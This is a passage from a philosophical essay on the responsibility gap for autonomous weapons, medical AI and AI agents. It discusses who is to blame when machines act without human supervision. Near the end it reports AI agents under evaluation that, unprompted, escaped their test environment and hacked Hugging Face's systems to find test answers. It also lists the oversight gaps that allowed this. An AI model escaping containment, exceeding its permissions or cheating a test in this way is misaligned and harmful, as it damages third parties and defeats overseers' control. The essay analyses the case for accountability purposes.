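The philosopher Zac Cogley raises a better objection in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it meets both conditions, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. We would still ask whether she deserves punishment, however good the battalion's record is. Cogley is right that we can't answer this question by pointing to a safety record. But we ask it about the soldier because she is a moral agent. If the weapon isn't one, the deaths it causes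 may be more like the collapse of the bridge than the soldier's crime.

Sparrow's other argument, which follows Thomas Nagel, is that we must treat our enemies as people even in war, and that sending a robot to kill them expresses contempt. Simpson and Müller expect this impression to fade as robots become familiar, as it did with artillery. Sparrow agrees that standards of respect are partly conventional, but says that present conventions still matter. Ideas about what counts as mutilating a corpse also vary, yet mutilating one is still a war crime. The argument from respect may be a better argument for a ban than the one from 2007, but it doesn't need a responsibility gap, since it would apply even if an officer were fully responsible for every death.

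### Punishing a machine

The remaining candidate is the weapon itself. According to Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. We may be unable to punish a particular criminal in practice, but it must make sense to do so. An army could dock an intelligent weapon's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment unless the weapon suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. If we punished an aircraft for dropping a bomb and then learned that another aircraft had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one.

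A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier. Armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid such losses. Sparrow therefore thinks that building a weapon that could answer for its crimes would defeat the purpose.

The link between responsibility and suffering is questionable. The owner of a damaged car can blame a careless driver without wanting him to suffer. Sparrow admits in a note that offenders may not need to suffer if the aim of punishment is to educate or rehabilitate them.

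Cogley's case for punishing robots builds on this possibility. A robot that works among people will sometimes do wrong, and it needs a way to learn from their criticism. He imagines a state called "machine guilt", which registers that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and changes how the robot evaluates similar actions. The robot feels no pain, but Cogley thinks it could acknowledge what it did, and getting wrongdoers to do this is one purpose of blame.

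He argues that people could also destroy or disable the robot to express condemnation, deter others or restore trust. He writes this as "punishment*" because it may not be real punishment if it doesn't harm the robot. He thinks armies could send the robot to war without wronging it, since it can't suffer and has few aims of its own.

People may be willing to blame robots. Cogley describes an experiment in which participants had to find seven items to win a game judged by a robot called Robovie. They all found enough items, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the result shows that people will blame a robot but not that the robot deserves blame.

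Cogley's proposal also has an awkward consequence, which he acknowledges. Engineers could program the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Punishing it would then be unnecessary, and the process would look much like fixing a faulty machine. He adds that punishing robots for war crimes would show that *we* take responsibility for enemy deaths, but that sounds more like an argument for holding people responsible than for blaming robots.

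### AI personhood

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign wherever this is useful. They set aside the question of whether machines really are persons. One of their models is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused. The law does this because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks ships are conscious.

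They imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. Requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian would be simpler, but they expect some owners will die or hide. Other owners may argue that they didn't control or foresee what their agent did.

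Unlike a ship, an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and continue under a new identity, much as a dishonest company can close and reopen under another name. Leibo and colleagues therefore discuss making agents register before they can do business, and requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it breaks the rules.

This could help victims get compensation, which Danaher already considered the easier problem, but it wouldn't give them anyone to blame. It could also benefit owners more than victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners gave their slaves to do business with. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund, and a modern version might limit an AI company's liability in the same way.

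Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that AI systems trained to maximise a score can't respond to norms. An agent that responds to norms treats some limits as absolute and stops before crossing one, whatever it would gain by continuing. Sarma says that current language models can't do this because they are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would rate highly. This method combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score, so a system would give up 100 points of accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only raises the score for refusing, so a clever prompt can still make complying score higher.

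Sarma concludes that these systems are mere instruments, that the responsibility gap is a "mirage", and that designers, deployers and operators bear all the responsibility. The argument that the systems are mere instruments is doubtful, because the score used to train a model need not determine everything the model does afterwards. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it led to people who can refuse to compromise their principles.

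Even if Sarma is right about the machines, the conclusion about the gap doesn't follow. Sparrow also believes the weapon isn't responsible, and he uses this as a premise in his argument for a gap. The designers or operators would still have to meet the control and knowledge conditions to be blameworthy.

The two proposals are more compatible than they look. A court can seize an agent's money whether or not the agent responds to norms. But if Sarma is right, the agent would break a rule whenever doing so was worth the fine. Fines would deter it only if they were large and it expected to get caught.

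### If machines could answer for themselves

If a weapon could be morally responsible, Sparrow's argument would fail at its last candidate for blame, because the weapon itself could be tried for bombing the prisoners. But if responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, armies using such weapons would be sending persons into battle, and might owe them the same care as human soldiers. If Cogley's machine guilt is enough for responsibility, armies would avoid this problem, but the prisoners' relatives might reasonably doubt that destroying a machine that feels nothing does justice to the dead.

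The people around the weapon would not automatically be innocent either. When a soldier murders prisoners, we can blame both him and the officer who ignored his earlier threats to do so. Similarly, a manufacturer that skipped important tests would still be to blame for skipping them, even if a court had convicted its robot. Companies would have an incentive to deny this, and Danaher's worry about robots designed to attract blame would become more serious.

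Even if some machines could be morally responsible for their actions, the responsibility gap would remain for simpler ones. A weapon could be too simple to be held responsible and still do something nobody foresaw.

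## Why philosophers begin with no human in the system

When Matthias's elevator strands the executive and Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, nobody has approved what the machine does and nobody is standing by to stop it. Many later philosophers start from cases of the same kind, including some who think that Matthias and Sparrow are wrong. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, discusses a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, and argues that its commander is partly responsible. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, hold the users of autonomous machines responsible for what the machines do. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), denies that such machines have to create a gap at all, while Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*,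 insists that a gap would be a problem by definition. They reach very different conclusions from similar descriptions:

| Text | Wording about the human when the machine acts | People elsewhere in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | "to act without human intervention" | Manufacturer, programmer, operator |
| Sparrow | "a decision taken by the AWS" (autonomous weapon system) | Designers, commanding officer |
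| Himmelreich | "without a human in the loop" | Commander |
| Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke | "without human supervision or control" | User, manufacturer |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | "designed to kill without human intervention" | Developers, users |
| Champagne | "robotic autonomy means giving up human control" | Programmers, people who release the robot |

These six texts are only a sample, so they don't show how common the pattern is. *The impact of digital health technologies on moral responsibility*, a review of writing on medicine, is the closest thing to a count. It searched five databases and found 34 relevant articles, but it sorted them by the aspect of responsibility they discuss, not by where the human was in the system.

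Not every discussion begins without a human. Schulzke starts with the military chain of command, and Miller treats weapons with humans in, on and out of the loop separately. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* opens with a radiologist who makes the final decision, and remarks that many other discussions concentrate on self-driving cars and military robots. Those examples partly explain why philosophers often leave humans out, since self-driving cars are meant to work without a driver. Philosophers have at least six other reasons for leaving out the supervisor, some of which they state and some of which we have to infer.

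### Places without an expert

Matthias explains in a footnote about the lung-cancer program why he begins with no human in the system. He considers what he calls the trivial solution, in which a human expert checks every diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He rejects this because the program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. If every machine could come with an expert to control it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Two decades later, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses almost the same example, a program that looks for lung cancer in regions with too few radiologists.

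This is a good reason for leaving the pathologist out of that example, but it doesn't apply to machines in general. Hospitals with plenty of radiologists may also want AI, because it can be more accurate than the radiologists. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* cites a program for reading mammograms that reduced missed cancers by 9.4% and false alarms by 5.7%, compared with radiologists in the United States. A hospital could use a program like this and keep its radiologists.

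Even a rural clinic has options between an expert beside every machine and no expert at all. Since most of the program's errors are false alarms, a pathologist in a distant city could catch them by looking only at the slides it marks as cancerous. Somebody at the clinic also has to take the biopsy and give the patient the result. She can't check the diagnosis, but she could tell the patient that the program often raises false alarms and suggest a second test.

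### The hardest case

Leaving out the supervisor also makes it easier to test whether anyone else is responsible. Suppose a sergeant had been watching Sparrow's aircraft on a screen, with a button that could call off the attack, and had looked away at the wrong moment. Most of us would blame her and debate how closely she should have been watching. We would learn little about whether the designers or the commanding officer were responsible. Sparrow doesn't give this reason, but it fits the rest of his scenario. He also rules out targeting errors and confused orders, either of which would have easily explained what went wrong.

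Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke come closer to stating it. They criticise the philosopher Sebastian Köhler's comparison of autonomous machines to trained dogs. If a trained dog hurts someone, we blame the person who was using and supervising it, or the trainer if the training was bad. They object that this works only for supervised machines, which create weaker responsibility gaps, and that the most challenging cases involve little or no supervision. Leibo and colleagues similarly write that agents with no identifiable human owner are the most difficult challenge and shape much of their thinking about AI agents.

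Starting with the hardest case is a reasonable method. An engineer checks whether a bridge is safe by calculating what happens when it is full of trucks, because a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry bicycles. It is less obvious that this method works for responsibility, since a supervised machine may not be an easier case than an unsupervised one.

### One suspect at a time

Himmelreich observes that arguments for a responsibility gap often proceed by elimination, as Sparrow's does. It is a fairly direct inference that this method encourages philosophers to leave out the supervisor.

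Eliminating candidates for responsibility is easiest when they did separate things at separate times. In Sparrow's example, the designers finish their work before the officer gives her order, and she gives it before the aircraft chooses a target, so Sparrow can consider them one by one. The sergeant at the screen would make this much harder. Whether she should have called off the attack depends on what the designers chose to display, how well the officer had trained her, and how many seconds she had to decide. We can't judge her without looking at what the others did, and how we judge them may depend on what they could reasonably expect from her.

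Himmelreich simplifies further by considering only the commander and the weapon. He sets aside developers, politicians and shared responsibility, although he notes that other philosophers have proposed all of these. Leaving them out doesn't weaken his argument that the commander is partly responsible, because one responsible person is enough to refute the claim that nobody is responsible. Someone defending that claim would have to consider every candidate.

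### Definitions of autonomy

Some authors exclude the human supervisor when they define their terms. In their first footnote, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke define an autonomous machine as one that can carry out tasks without human supervision or control. The US government defines autonomous weapons in similar language. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), its definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

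The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group negotiating over these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), has a comparable definition. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes a more recent version from the group's chair, in which the weapon can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operating the system".

Nobody in the sample says that official definitions led them to leave out the supervisor. The US definition could not have influenced Matthias and Sparrow, who published before the Department of Defense first issued its directive in 2012. It more plausibly influenced later writers, who could take the definition as given and go straight to the question of blame.

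However, the official definitions don't require humans to be absent. The US definition includes weapons with an operator who can watch and override them, as long as they can carry on without her. The UN chair's wording even mentions a human who is operating the system. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that autonomy in robotics is a matter of degree, relative to human control. These definitions describe what a machine can do without help, so a philosopher who concludes from them that the machine has no supervisor is adding an assumption.

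### Taking over a person's job

People often define AI as technology that can take over tasks that humans need natural intelligence to do. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* suggests that this definition is a clue to why there might be responsibility gaps. When a machine that can't be responsible takes over a task from a person who was responsible for doing it well, we naturally ask who is responsible now.

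Himmelreich's drone is a good example. With today's remotely controlled drones, he explains, a person decides whether to bomb a target. Some armed forces call this person the Joint Terminal Attack Controller. A controller who chose to bomb surrendering soldiers would probably be responsible. An autonomous drone makes that decision itself, so there is no longer a human in the role that carried the blame.

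The idea that a responsibility gap arises when a machine takes over a responsible person's job doesn't fit every machine in the literature. Matthias describes the robot dog as a toy and a replacement for a pet, and people don't hold a real dog morally responsible for knocking over a child. If the robot dog creates a gap, the gap has another cause.

Even when a machine replaces a worker, other people usually remain involved. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke imagine a manager who hires a data analyst and gives her access to sensitive data, which she leaks by mistake. They consider the manager responsible for hiring her and giving her access, and the analyst partly responsible too. If a program had replaced the analyst, it would not be obvious who bore her share of the responsibility, but the manager would still have chosen the program and given it the data.

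Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, asks whether such systems replace human will or extend it, and argues that people who use them as extensions can keep both control and responsibility. A soldier who sends a drone to destroy a particular bridge, for example, may be using it much as he would use a guided missile. If so, he remains responsible, and nobody else needs to inherit his responsibility. The argument is less convincing for a drone that patrols a region for days and selects its own targets.

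### Machines of the future

When Sparrow wrote in 2007, he knew that most military robots still needed some human supervision. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which the press described as a robot army, was quick to insist to him that a human would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow agrees that such a rule would avoid his dilemma in "the short-to-medium term", but he doubts that armies would keep the rule.

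One reason is speed. He expects that pilots and supervisors will often have too little time to make a decision, especially in air combat. A supervisor on the ground also depends on a communications link, which the enemy can jam or destroy, and a weapon that has to wait for approval might then be useless. Finally, he thinks weapons that need approval will be at a disadvantage against weapons that don't, so once one country stops requiring approval, every other country will have a strong incentive to do the same.

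These are good reasons to take the scenario seriously, but they don't show that it is inevitable. Countries also have good military reasons to use chemical weapons, and most have agreed not to. Negotiations over autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that governments agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement. Most favour a legally binding one, but the United States and Russia are reluctant.

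Later philosophers also write about machines they expect rather than machines that exist. Himmelreich begins with "future weapons", though he expects only some of them to be autonomous. Champagne says that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. He calls a robot "autonomous" only if it has something like free will, and says that if a manufacturer had some input into a particular deed, the robot wasn't truly autonomous.

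This strict definition makes the argument for a gap too easy. If a robot counts as autonomous only when no manufacturer had any input into what it did, then manufacturers lack control over autonomous robots by definition. The definition is also hard to reconcile with his use of Matthias's elevator as a real example. The elevator learns from its passengers, but its manufacturer decided that it should learn to reduce waiting times, which surely counts as some input.

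Engineers sometimes use the human-free case as a warning instead of a forecast. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, review and test without any people. It describes this as "a process with no principal", meaning that the decision is nobody's, so nobody is answerable for it. But it treats this as the extreme end of a scale, and adds that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can intervene or halt them.

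### Three ways to remove a person

The phrase "no human in the system" can mean at least three different things:

- Nobody is present when the machine acts. The person who switched it on may be asleep or out of radio contact.
- Somebody is present but doesn't understand the system well enough to tell whether it is making a mistake.
- The description leaves people out, even though they were involved.

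A description of what a machine did can include a person who was absent when it acted. In Himmelreich's drone example, nobody approves the bombing, but the story begins with a commander who orders the drone to patrol the region and engage legitimate targets. A shorter version, "an autonomous drone bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender", would also be true, but it would leave out the commander, and Himmelreich's argument is that he or she controlled the *risk* of such a bombing.

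IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article on the website of a technology ethics institute, describes a typical scenario as one where an officer or commander has authorised the weapon's use. Matthias also includes people, adding in another footnote that society as a whole decides to use the risky cancer program because it assumes the benefits outweigh the risks. A health minister or hospital director would be a more definite candidate for blame than "society".

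US military rules make the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines autonomous weapons by what they can do without an operator, but still requires the people who authorise, direct or operate them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. It also calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a period and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A person must therefore have decided where and for how long the weapon may fire, even if no one is watching when it does.

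The UN draft also combines the two ideas. ThePrint reports that it calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that attack without human intervention. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the draft would also prohibit using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. That provision addresses a lack of understanding, which having a person next to the weapon would not necessarily fix.

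A possible real case comes from Libya, where a drone called Kargu-2 may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data connection to its operator. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a 2020 report by a UN panel about the drone. If the report is right, the operator couldn't have stopped the attack without that connection. But we can still ask who launched the drone, what they knew about it, and why they let it fly without a connection. The chapter calls it a problematic view of technology to claim that no humans are involved in creating AI systems, though it allows that some AI systems already design others.

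The person present when a system is used may also not be the one who understands it best. The radiologist in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* has the X-ray in front of him and makes the final decision, but he can't find out why the program disagrees with him. The program's designers may know much more about its weaknesses, but they aren't there and have never heard of the patient.

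### Whether the hardest case settles the others

If the case without a supervisor is the hardest, solving it may seem to solve the rest. The rule would be that if someone is responsible when nobody supervises a machine, someone is still responsible after we add a supervisor. The reasoning is that the supervisor is one more candidate for responsibility, and all the earlier candidates remain. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke don't state this rule, but it fits their view that supervised machines create only weaker responsibility gaps.

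One test of the rule is a hospital where a program reads X-rays and no doctor looks at them. The program calls a malignant tumour benign, and the patient dies. The manager who decided not to have a doctor look at the X-rays seems blameworthy, assuming a careful manager would have kept someone to check the results.

We can now add the radiologist from *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, who believes the tumour may be malignant. The program, which has a better record than he does, rates it benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the program several times before and been wrong. He therefore defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Without the program, he would have stuck to his own diagnosis. The manager can now say that she gave every patient an expert, and the radiologist can say that he followed the more reliable opinion, so it is no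 longer clear that either did anything wrong.

The rule fails because adding the radiologist changes what the manager did, as well as adding another candidate for blame. Employing him was the precaution she neglected in the first version, so we can't add him and leave her conduct exactly as careless as it was.

One could save the rule by insisting that the radiologist is responsible. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that we can trace responsibility to whoever chose to delegate a task to a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* illustrates his view with clinicians who use software to run a lottery for scarce hospital resources, and says they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. This is plausible for the lottery, because the clinicians chose to let chance decide and the software did what they wanted. But the radiologist wanted a correct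 diagnosis and chose the method most likely to provide one. He should explain his decision to the family, but he has a good explanation, so he could be answerable without being to blame.

Sparrow gives a similar example, in which a computer on a fighter aircraft interprets radar signals and shows the pilot icons that mark each object as a friend or an enemy. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he has to decide quickly and relies on the icons. If they are wrong, Sparrow doubts that we can hold him responsible for the consequences, and he concludes that a version of the problem arises "even when human beings have the last word". This qualifies his claim that human approval would avoid the dilemma for now, because approval helps only if the person can independently judge what he is approving.

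Research on committees also gives reason to doubt that involving more people always means more responsibility. Suppose three people are deciding whether to hire a lecturer. They vote separately on whether she is good at research and whether she is good at teaching, and the committee hires her if she wins both votes. The first member votes yes on both questions, the second only on research, and the third only on teaching. She wins each vote by two to one, although two of the three members think she fails one requirement. If she turns out to be a terrible lecturer, those two can say they never thought she should get the job, and the first can say that one person's votes decided nothing.

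*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures for combining people's judgements. Any procedure that avoids both a responsibility gap and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. A real committee therefore has at least one of the two problems. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a supervisor and a machine, and fragmented responsibility may be better than none. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible for groups of humans and AI agents under certain formal conditions. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real organisations meet those conditions.

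Some recent papers find a responsibility gap even where a human supervises the system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap", which can arise when an AI system represents a human user but has some autonomy. For example, an assistant might answer a lawyer's emails in her name. She is nominally in charge, but she doesn't know how it arrives at its answers and has only limited influence over them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, argues that a nominal supervisor doesn't close responsibility gaps. It warns that requiring one may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff, who may not deserve the blame.

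A weaker version of the rule holds. If someone is responsible in the case without a supervisor, and the facts that make him responsible are still true after we add one, he is still responsible. A manufacturer that hid a dangerous fault from its customers isn't excused because one of them hired a person to watch the machine. But the manager's excuse shows that we have to check whether those facts are still true, which requires describing what the supervisor was there to do.

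The reverse inference fails too. Even if nobody is responsible when Sparrow's aircraft acts without supervision, someone may be responsible when the sergeant is supervising it. If she had enough time and information to call off the attack but looked away out of boredom, she is to blame for not stopping it.

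## What changes when the humans are put back

Some critics think that leaving the humans out may be convenient for philosophers but misunderstands what AI is. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio call this mistake *sociotechnical blindness*, which means looking only at an AI program and overlooking the people and institutions that build it, run it and give its output meaning.

Johnson and Verdicchio start from the fact that a program is lines of code, which affect nothing in the world until someone puts them into a computer and connects it to something, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a stock exchange. Even then, a trading program's bid counts as a purchase only because the exchange has rules about bids and people think shares are worth having. They compare imagining AI running without humans to imagining a stock exchange where bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in money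 and the companies behind the shares have gone. Numbers would still change on a screen, but it is hard to see what the bots would be buying.

Sociotechnical accounts distinguish the program or robot from the *AI system*, which also includes the people and social arrangements around it. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of a program that a government agency uses to find welfare fraud. Whether it treats claimants fairly depends partly on the code, but also on whether civil servants may ignore its advice and whether claimants can appeal. Kudina and van de Poel add that AI, unlike older technology, introduces artificial agents that adapt by themselves. So the machine still has an active role when the humans are put back. Kropp and Renner, writing about automated healthcare, similarly hold that a robot can't act without people to deploy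 and maintain it, but that these people's work also depends on the robot.

### Limits on what a machine can do

*AI Anxiety* is mostly about fears of a robot takeover. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) apply the same criticism to Matthias's example of a galloping robot dog that collides with a child. Matthias calls the collision unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving battery power, and the ability to gallop, should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. If a careful designer would have thought of this, the supposed gap is ordinary negligence.

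They also argue that autonomous machines are less unpredictable than they seem. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can't say where it will go next, but she can be sure it won't climb the walls, because it has no parts for climbing. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from other users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. People choose a machine's sensors, moving parts and code, and these choices limit what can go wrong.

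The limits are narrow for a vacuum cleaner but very wide for an AI agent that can write and run its own code. An engineer who gives an agent this ability lets it do almost anything its computer and network connection permit, so she can infer little from the limits about what it will actually do. She still chose to give it that ability. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that people who release a robot capable of harming humans will be responsible for the consequences, but their argument establishes only causal responsibility, not blame.

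### Two decisions

People may still have to answer for a machine that nobody can control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility*, argues that a world with no human responsibility for machines would require people to build and accept machines that nobody can understand or control, and to decide separately to accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. They could make either decision without the other. Under strict liability, for example, the law already holds companies responsible for some things they could not control.

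Johnson is mainly concerned with accountability, which she defines, following Mark Bovens, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. For instance, an engineer whose bridge has fallen down might face a public inquiry. His obligations to the inquiry depend on the law, his profession's code of conduct and public expectations, none of which follows from the physics of bridges.

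Similarly, Johnson thinks that nothing about a learning robot determines who must answer for it. People might hold the manufacturer accountable, divide accountability among several parties, expect the robot to explain itself, or accept that no human is responsible. She favours keeping humans responsible because this puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe. If a responsibility gap appears, she argues, it will be because people chose it, not because the technology was complex.

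She also accuses Matthias and Sparrow of treating uncontrollable machines as inevitable. Funders, regulators and customers influence which machines engineers build, and talk of an inevitable gap may make people comfortable with one. The accusation is rather unfair to Sparrow, who describes the gap to persuade armies not to use the weapons, and so presumably thinks they have a choice. It is a fairer criticism of Matthias, who expects society to keep using learning machines because they are useful.

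Johnson's argument works better for explanations than for blame, because people can decide who has to explain a harm or pay for it, but they can't make someone blameworthy by agreeing to blame him. Suppose a new law made elevator programmers answer to every passenger who waited too long. Matthias's stranded executive would then have someone to complain to, and the programmers would have a reason to be more careful. But if they had already taken every reasonable precaution, the law would not mean they had done anything wrong.

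### Acting together with a machine

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that some machines act, but denies that they act alone. He distinguishes several levels of agency. A simple agent pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may work under a supervisor who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change what it does. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has all of these abilities except those of a responsible agent.

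He compares the car to a small child. When a child plays with her toys while her parents watch, she is acting on her own. When her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are doing the job together, even if she does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set the rules, and somebody can stop the car or change how it drives.

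Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is supervising. We would hold the adult responsible. He thinks we should approach machines in the same way, and ask which of the people involved is most responsible instead of wondering whether anyone is. For a car, he suggests asking:

- Who is supervising it?
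- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the best position to monitor what it does on the road?
- Who understands, at least roughly, how it works?

Two companies assigned responsibility differently after crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, which was in autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can make sense, depending on whether the person in the car or the company's engineers are supervising it. The case is harder when somebody buys a car that the company keeps updating, because the owner decides where it goes and the company decides how it gets there. Nyholm leaves open how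 they should share responsibility.

The bank robbery differs from a car crash because the adult wanted a robbery, while a passenger on her way to buy groceries doesn't want to hit anyone. The comparison explains why she is responsible for the trip, but not why she would be responsible for an accident she neither intended nor expected. The company's engineers can update the software after a crash and so prevent the next one, but this doesn't show that they could have prevented the one that already happened.

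Some philosophers object that a car can't collaborate with anybody because it lacks the abilities that acting together requires. They would say the passenger is using a tool. The distinction makes little difference for assigning blame, since we look to the humans in either case.

Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of robots that no longer acted on anyone's behalf. His example is a military robot that magically appears on a battlefield and joins the fighting. But a machine with known makers could also escape control, if it started out working on a task they gave it and then did something that none of them wanted.

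### Close and distant support

Another approach treats present-day AI as support for human action and asks how closely the human is involved. A translation program that needs someone to type in each sentence gives *close* support. A program that collects images from its own cameras and sorts them for weeks without help gives *distant* support, as does Sparrow's aircraft. On this view, even a distant system supports human action, because people designed it, trained it and chose its purpose. The view is meant only for machines with a fairly narrow range of abilities. A machine that could handle new tasks as flexibly as a person might count as the author of its own actions.

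AI agents have made this distinction harder to apply. Language models used to be a good example of close support because they mostly responded to what people typed. Agents built on the same kind of model can now work on their own for days at a wide variety of tasks.

Those who think of AI in this way also complain that "responsibility" is too coarse a word. It suggests one person making an accusation and another answering it, but an AI system usually involves many people who owe one another different things. We could ask several narrower questions instead of asking who is responsible for what Sparrow's aircraft did. Did the officer have a duty to prevent the massacre? Is she to blame, or did she do everything her duty required? Does the manufacturer owe the families compensation, and should it have warned the army? Supporters of this approach think that all these questions have answers once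 we know enough about the case, and therefore that no gap remains.

The narrower questions are useful, partly because they stop us from mistaking a duty to pay for proof of guilt. They can show exactly where a responsibility gap is, but they can't guarantee that there isn't one. The answer to who is to blame may still be "nobody", which is the answer that worried Sparrow.

### In defence of the simpler story

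Philosophers who leave people out of their examples can say they are isolating the effect of the machine's autonomy, much as physicists ignore air resistance to work out how objects fall. That simplification works for a cannonball but not for a feather, so physicists have to check whether what they ignored matters in each case. The people involved are quite likely to matter when the question is who deserves blame.

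Johnson and Verdicchio grant that stories about future machines have a use, perhaps as cautionary tales about how not to design AI. The stories have become more realistic since they wrote. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes AI agents that took about 17,600 recorded actions in roughly four and a half days. That is one every 22 seconds, day and night, so no single person could sensibly have approved each one. "No human in the loop" can accurately describe what happened over those days, even though people had built the agents and set them to work.

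### One incident, described twice

Dubach discusses a case from July 2026. In a description that mentions only the machines, a group of AI agents was taking a test of hacking ability. Without being told to, the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

All of that is true, and many people described the incident in similar terms. Toner (2026), a former board member of OpenAI, which was testing the agents, called it the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the models "went rogue". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, wrote that the agents had seemingly acted "without express instruction by humans".

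This description shows that nobody at OpenAI is to blame in the way that someone who orders a burglary is. But we can't tell from it whether anyone was careless, because it leaves out everyone who could have been. A reader who knew nothing else might easily conclude there was a responsibility gap.

Calling the agents "rogue" doesn't settle who is responsible either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejected the word because the agent did what OpenAI had asked, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended. But he did not excuse the company. "You're building the AI," he said. "You have to be able to contain it."

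We can now add the people. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had intentionally left some safeguards off, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a longer account, which still spoke of "dangerous actions that no human directed" but also described several human decisions:

| What people at OpenAI did | Why it might count against them | What they could say in reply |
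|---|---|---|
| Used a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of their models had ever solved | Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere | An easy test would not show what the models can do |
| Left off protections that customers' versions have | Some of these protections make such behaviour far less common | The test was meant to measure abilities without them |
| Built a test environment that was not fully cut off from the internet | A complete separation would have been safer | They had tested the environment and did not know about its flaws |
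| Did not monitor this test as they monitored much of their other work | Monitoring could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in | That estimate is for the monitoring in use after the incident |

Each of these decisions, taken alone, has a plausible defence. Joshua Saxe, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said the testing itself was "totally normal", although he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world.

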